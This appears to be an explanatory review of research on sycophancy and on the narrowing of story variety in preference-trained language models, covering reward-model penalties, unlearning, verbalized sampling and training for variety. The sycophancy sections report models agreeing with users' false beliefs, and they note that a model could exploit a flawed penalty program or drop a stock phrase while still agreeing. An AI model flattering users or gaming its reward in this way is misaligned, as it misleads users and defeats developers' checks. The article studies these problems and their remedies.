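Developers could start with the preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting a wider range of annotators and checking that the data include enough cases in which the user is wrong. Developers can also give the reward model better instructions. Before having the reward model score a conversation, Sharma and colleagues added an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant acknowledged the request. Best-of-n sampling produced less sycophantic replies with this addition than without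 it.

In another test, Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic and used the original reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic. A judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest change to the trained policy that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In the earlier example, where agreeing replies scored 0.5 too high, the penalty would be 0.5 and agreement would stay at 20%. If corrections already scored higher, there would be no penalty.

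Penalising agreement with false beliefs requires a program that can recognise both a false belief and a reply that endorses it, including by omission or a sympathetic tone. A model could learn to exploit the program's mistakes, as happens with any over-optimised reward. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. Penalties for length have made models overconfident, so developers would also need to check whether a penalty for agreement has side effects, such as needless contradiction.

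Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, tried to remove sycophancy from models that had already been trained. They told each model to act as a sycophantic assistant and collected its replies to 400 prompts. They then removed that instruction from the prompts and trained the model to make the same replies less likely. The method used no reward model and no new human feedback.

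Many of these replies began with phrases such as "You are absolutely right!" In ordinary unlearning, the opening words had an outsized influence on training, so a model could satisfy the objective by dropping the phrase while still agreeing with the user. Ling and colleagues therefore gave the first 15 tokens much less weight than the rest.

When users stated an opinion in questions about politics, philosophy and language research, Llama-3-8B's answers matched it 90% of the time on average before unlearning and 49% afterwards, close to the rate for random answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell only from 91% to 77%. Both small models' scores for general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed.

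Both models also scored higher for creative writing, although the size of the gain depended on the judge. The LitBench reward model, trained on Reddit readers' votes, rated the new Llama's stories above the original's 88% of the time, and the new Qwen's 70% of the time. On a separate writing test scored by an LLM, Llama rose only from 40.2 to 42.0 and Qwen from 31.1 to 34.2. No people compared the stories, and when crowdworkers had judged AI-written stories, they agreed with the reward model only slightly more often than chance.

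Among 30 versions of Llama, the less sycophantic ones consistently scored higher for creativity. But unlearning safety behaviour instead of sycophancy also raised Llama's score from the LLM judge, to 41.1, about half as large a gain, while sharply lowering Qwen's. Some of Llama's improvement may come from weakening its trained habits in general. Ling and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that reducing sycophancy caused the higher creativity scores. After unlearning, the models' texts also resembled one another less.

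## Why do trained models' stories come out alike?

Chatbots asked for a story with no other instructions often set it in a lighthouse. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 such stories from four small current models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Just over half contained the word "lighthouse", and 27% contained the name Elias, which was about 900 times as common as in a collection of recent English novels. At least one of 11 words, including "keeper", "clockmaker" and the names Mara and Elara, appeared in 88% of the stories. Unlike the "galactic" stories, which came from an experiment that pushed training too far, these came from finished products.

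Researchers call this narrowing diversity collapse, or mode collapse. It does little harm to any single story.

### Variety within a model and between models

A model may give nearly the same answer every time, and different models may give the same answers as each other. If one model always wrote about lighthouses and another always about circuses, each would lack variety, but a reader who used both would get two different stories. If both picked at random from the same hundred settings, each would be varied, but the second would add no new settings. Repetition within a model matters most to a writer who wants ten ideas, while similarity between models matters more when millions of people take their ideas from a few companies' models.

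Researchers usually measure how alike answers are with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for near-copies and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Researchers average it over pairs of answers from one model or from different models.

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct texts a set contains. Ten copies of one story score 1, ten unrelated stories score 10, and five copies each of two unrelated stories score 2. Nine copies of one story and one unrelated story score only 1.4, because a reader would rarely come across the unrelated one. The score also accounts for partial similarity, so two stories with a similarity of 0.8 score 1.4 as well.

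Stories with different wording can still repeat the same plot. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the start of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this, but in 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, and 16 used a bakery as a landmark. The researchers then had GPT-4 check how often the events of other stories recurred when models continued the same opening. Events in stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3 recurred often, even across the two models, while events in human stories rarely did. The test favours the human authors because it compared their plots only with models' continuations, and a hundred people continuing Kafka's story might also have repeated one another.

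### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison between models. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with ChatGPT and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

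These numbers are far above the similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests, but Jiang and colleagues give that figure as a guide to the scale, not a fair baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tried to supply a fairer one in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a length and format, which makes their embeddings similar even when the ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore took pairs of answers from the original study that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above 0.7, and between 20% and 32% exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported about 61% above 0.8, even with settings meant to increase variety. The comparison is rough, because Jiang and colleagues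 seem to have averaged the similarities for each request before counting. It suggests that the models do repeat ideas, but less than the raw scores imply.

Neither study has a human baseline. When Jiang and colleagues asked language models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, as people have done since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to a few prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of what they received.

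The original study described two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined answers from 43 open models and found that 90% used the river, only 3% used weaving, and the rest used many other comparisons. The models can therefore produce alternatives but rarely do, which leaves more hope for a remedy than if the alternatives had vanished.

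### Two explanations

One explanation is that the optimum of the training objective can turn small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose a model can open a story in ten equally likely ways, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher than the rest. With β = 0.1, that opening's share rises from 10% to 23%. With β = 0.02, it rises to 94%. Even if all ten openings are equally good, they stay equally common only if the reward model gives them exactly the same score.

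Reward models are unlikely to give equally good answers equal scores. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and found that reward models' scores matched the average ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally. Some of that drop is inevitable, because correlations weaken when the differences are small. But training acts on differences in score even when readers wouldn't notice them.

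The other explanation is that people like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, point to psychological research showing that people tend to prefer what is familiar and easy to process. They assume that the reward for a reply is its true quality plus a bonus for being typical:

r(y) = quality(y) + α × log π₀(y)

Here π₀(y) is the reply's probability under the reference model, and α is the strength of the liking for typical text. With this reward, the best policy becomes

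π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(quality(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among replies of equal quality, training therefore raises the original probabilities to a power above one and rescales them to add up to 100%. Suppose four equally good openings have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and α is twice β, which makes the power 3. The cubes are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, and dividing each by their sum, 0.1, gives new probabilities of 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. If the openings have nothing in common, a large sample's Vendi score falls from 3.6 to 2.4. The least common opening almost disappears, although it is as good as the others.

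Zhang and colleagues tested for the bonus using people's ratings of chatbot replies in HelpSteer, a public dataset. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. Replies with a higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model.

This is good evidence that the preference exists, but weaker evidence that it causes the collapse. Equally correct replies may still differ in quality, and a clear, well-organised reply is probably also more typical. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole reply. For a 200-token reply, an estimate of 0.57 using the average is equivalent to only about 0.003 using the total, which would give a power of 1.03 at β = 0.1. The effect may be larger for stories, where quality is harder to judge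 and familiarity can influence ratings more, but HelpSteer can't show that.

### Is preference training the main culprit?

Both explanations attribute the similarity to preference training, and early evidence supported this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues found RLHF with PPO made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts. The 2023 study found no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

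Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity through each stage of training. They used three lines of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, all trained from the same base model. They had each version write 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, and used embeddings to measure how varied the answers were.

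| Share of the base model's variety that remains | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety came during supervised fine-tuning, when the model imitated about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct line started from that narrowed model and regained some variety by imitating replies from a wider range of sources. DPO then removed most of what it had regained. Which stage reduces variety most therefore depends on the data the model learned from earlier. The study does not isolate the effect of human feedback, because GPT models judged some of the preference pairs and the last stage used checkable rewards.

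For stories, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in both finished lines, out of a possible 16. The vocabulary became more varied at the same time, so a simple count of different words would not have shown the drop. An LLM judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, while RL-Zero kept its variety but wrote no better than the base model. Some of the lost variety was presumably incoherence. Nobody has found a way to test for this in fiction, but on tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could look at correct answers alone. When they did, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on one coding test.

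In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the answer also depends on which kind of variety one measures. They had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue stories from *The New Yorker*, with five continuations of each opening. Across different stories, the base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors'. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 0.84 times the human level, and DPO cut it to about half. But among continuations of the same opening, supervised fine-tuning removed only 17% of the base model's variety, and DPO brought the total loss to around 60%. Most of the variety in style across stories was therefore gone before preference training, which then made the continuations of any one story more alike.

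The plots became calmer too. The share of sentences expressing conflict fell from 47% in the base model to under 8% in the final one, compared with about 20% in the human stories. Software, not readers, made all these measurements. The base model received the story without the instruction that the later versions got, which may explain part of the first drop.

Zhang and colleagues found that each stage roughly halved the variety among poems from Tulu 3, another open model family. Variety fell from 45% in the base model to 21% after supervised fine-tuning and 11% after DPO.

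Supervised fine-tuning can cause the collapse without any preference training. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, and the collapse got worse as they added examples. Among the released Qwen and Llama models they compared, larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-trained models told less varied ones. A larger model can match its fine-tuning examples more closely, including their narrow range of subjects.

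Skobelev and colleagues show that imitation can also widen the range of a model's answers. They measured how often two of a model's answers to the same question match, and divided that by how often two people's answers match. If people agree 30% of the time, a ratio of 2 means that the model's answers agree 60% of the time. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four small models they tested started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on about 3,000 examples of people's answers, all four had typical ratios within 10% of 1. Training on fewer examples sometimes made the ratio worse. A survey question has only a few possible answers, so learning the full range of human fiction would take far more examples.

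Preference training is therefore not generally the main cause of the similarity, though it often removes much of the variety that remains. More data won't solve this problem, because the optimum in RLHF favours the highest-scoring texts even if the reward model has learned people's preferences perfectly. A model that imitates enough people, by contrast, will approach their actual range.

None of this fully explains the lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno searched the data used to train OLMo 3 after the base-model stage and found that fewer than 4% of its stories contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3% in the supervised examples, 8% in the preferred replies used for DPO and 11% in the reinforcement learning data. This fits the idea that the later stages spread the habit, but the researchers didn't check the rejected replies, so it isn't clear that the words made a story more likely to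 be preferred. Unless supervised fine-tuning had already made the name "Elias" likely, a preference for familiar text is a poor explanation, because the name is rare in ordinary writing. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid the fan fiction and adult content common in the data, and write harmless stories about keepers and clockmakers instead.

### Asking for several answers

The easiest remedy is a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for five responses at once, each with its probability. They reason that the most typical answer to a request for one joke is a well-worn joke, but if the request is for a range of jokes, the most typical answer is a range. When they asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", the examples from the ordinary prompt all had a woman called Elara leaving her partner. With the new prompt, one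 story was about an email from a friend, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses during a dance.

The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, as measured by embeddings. Thirty people per task also rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different).

| | One text per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
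|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, just asking for a list brought nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also casts doubt on the need for probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o gave 90% of them when asked for every one, up to a limit of 50, and 69% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Those questions had factual answers, so the probabilities may still help with poems and stories.

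An LLM judge rated quality somewhat lower when a model wrote five texts at once, though the drop was smaller in larger models. Asking the model to reason first, or spreading the requests over several turns, removed the drop in the larger models. People rated only variety, so nobody knows whether readers would like the more varied stories as much.

Schaeffer and colleagues got more variety from single answers by rewording the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the classifiable answers. The number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise, and the researchers didn't measure quality. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can't solve the problem, but the only change they tried was to stop the model from reasoning before it answered. With verbalized sampling, the variety of Tulu's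 poems stayed around 30% after DPO, nearly three times as high as with the ordinary prompt but well below the base model's 45%.

### Training for variety

Developers can also adjust preference training to favor unusual answers. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two methods from 2025. Lanchantin and colleagues mark replies as preferred when they are both good and rare, while Chung and colleagues give distinctive answers more weight in the training objective.

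How much quality is lost by favouring rare stories depends on the lowest score the developer will accept. Suppose a model writes three lighthouse stories that score 8 out of 10 and one about a swimming pool that scores 7. Ordinary preference training favours a lighthouse story. A method that favours rare stories among those scoring at least 7 would pick the swimming pool, which scores one point lower. If the minimum is 8, no quality is lost, but only lighthouse stories qualify. Either way, the developer has to trust the scores, and general-purpose reward models are poor at telling which of two competent texts people prefer.

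*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) instead uses supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to mark certain passages as creative and write them more as a base model would. People rated the resulting stories as more creative than the ordinary trained models' stories 70% of the time, and the researchers report no loss of quality. Those ratings were for creativity rather than variety, but in a separate comparison the stories were at least as varied as those from combinations of several models.

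Springer and colleagues' method starts much earlier, while the base model is still learning to predict text. A separate language model tags each passage in the training data with details such as its topic, location and characters, and the base model learns to predict the tags as well as the text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to write replies that fit their tags, but leaves out the loss on the tags themselves, so the model keeps generating tags much as it did before. When someone asks for a story, it first generates tags, perhaps including a setting in Baghdad, and then writes a story to match.

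In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this prevented about 85% of the loss of variety that ordinary fine-tuning caused. An LLM judge found the stories more varied than those of the ordinarily fine-tuned model at the same level of quality. The two models' average accuracy on general tests was almost identical, at 62.3% and 62.4%. But one sample story moves from a soaring crime rate to a decline in "the medical field" within a sentence, so more varied subjects don't guarantee a good story.

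The main drawback is that developers can't easily add the method to an existing model. When Springer and colleagues used the tags only during fine-tuning, most of the benefit disappeared. They also tested only small models, with no preference training afterwards. If a reward model gave lighthouse stories higher scores, preference training could still make the model more likely to pick the lighthouse tag.
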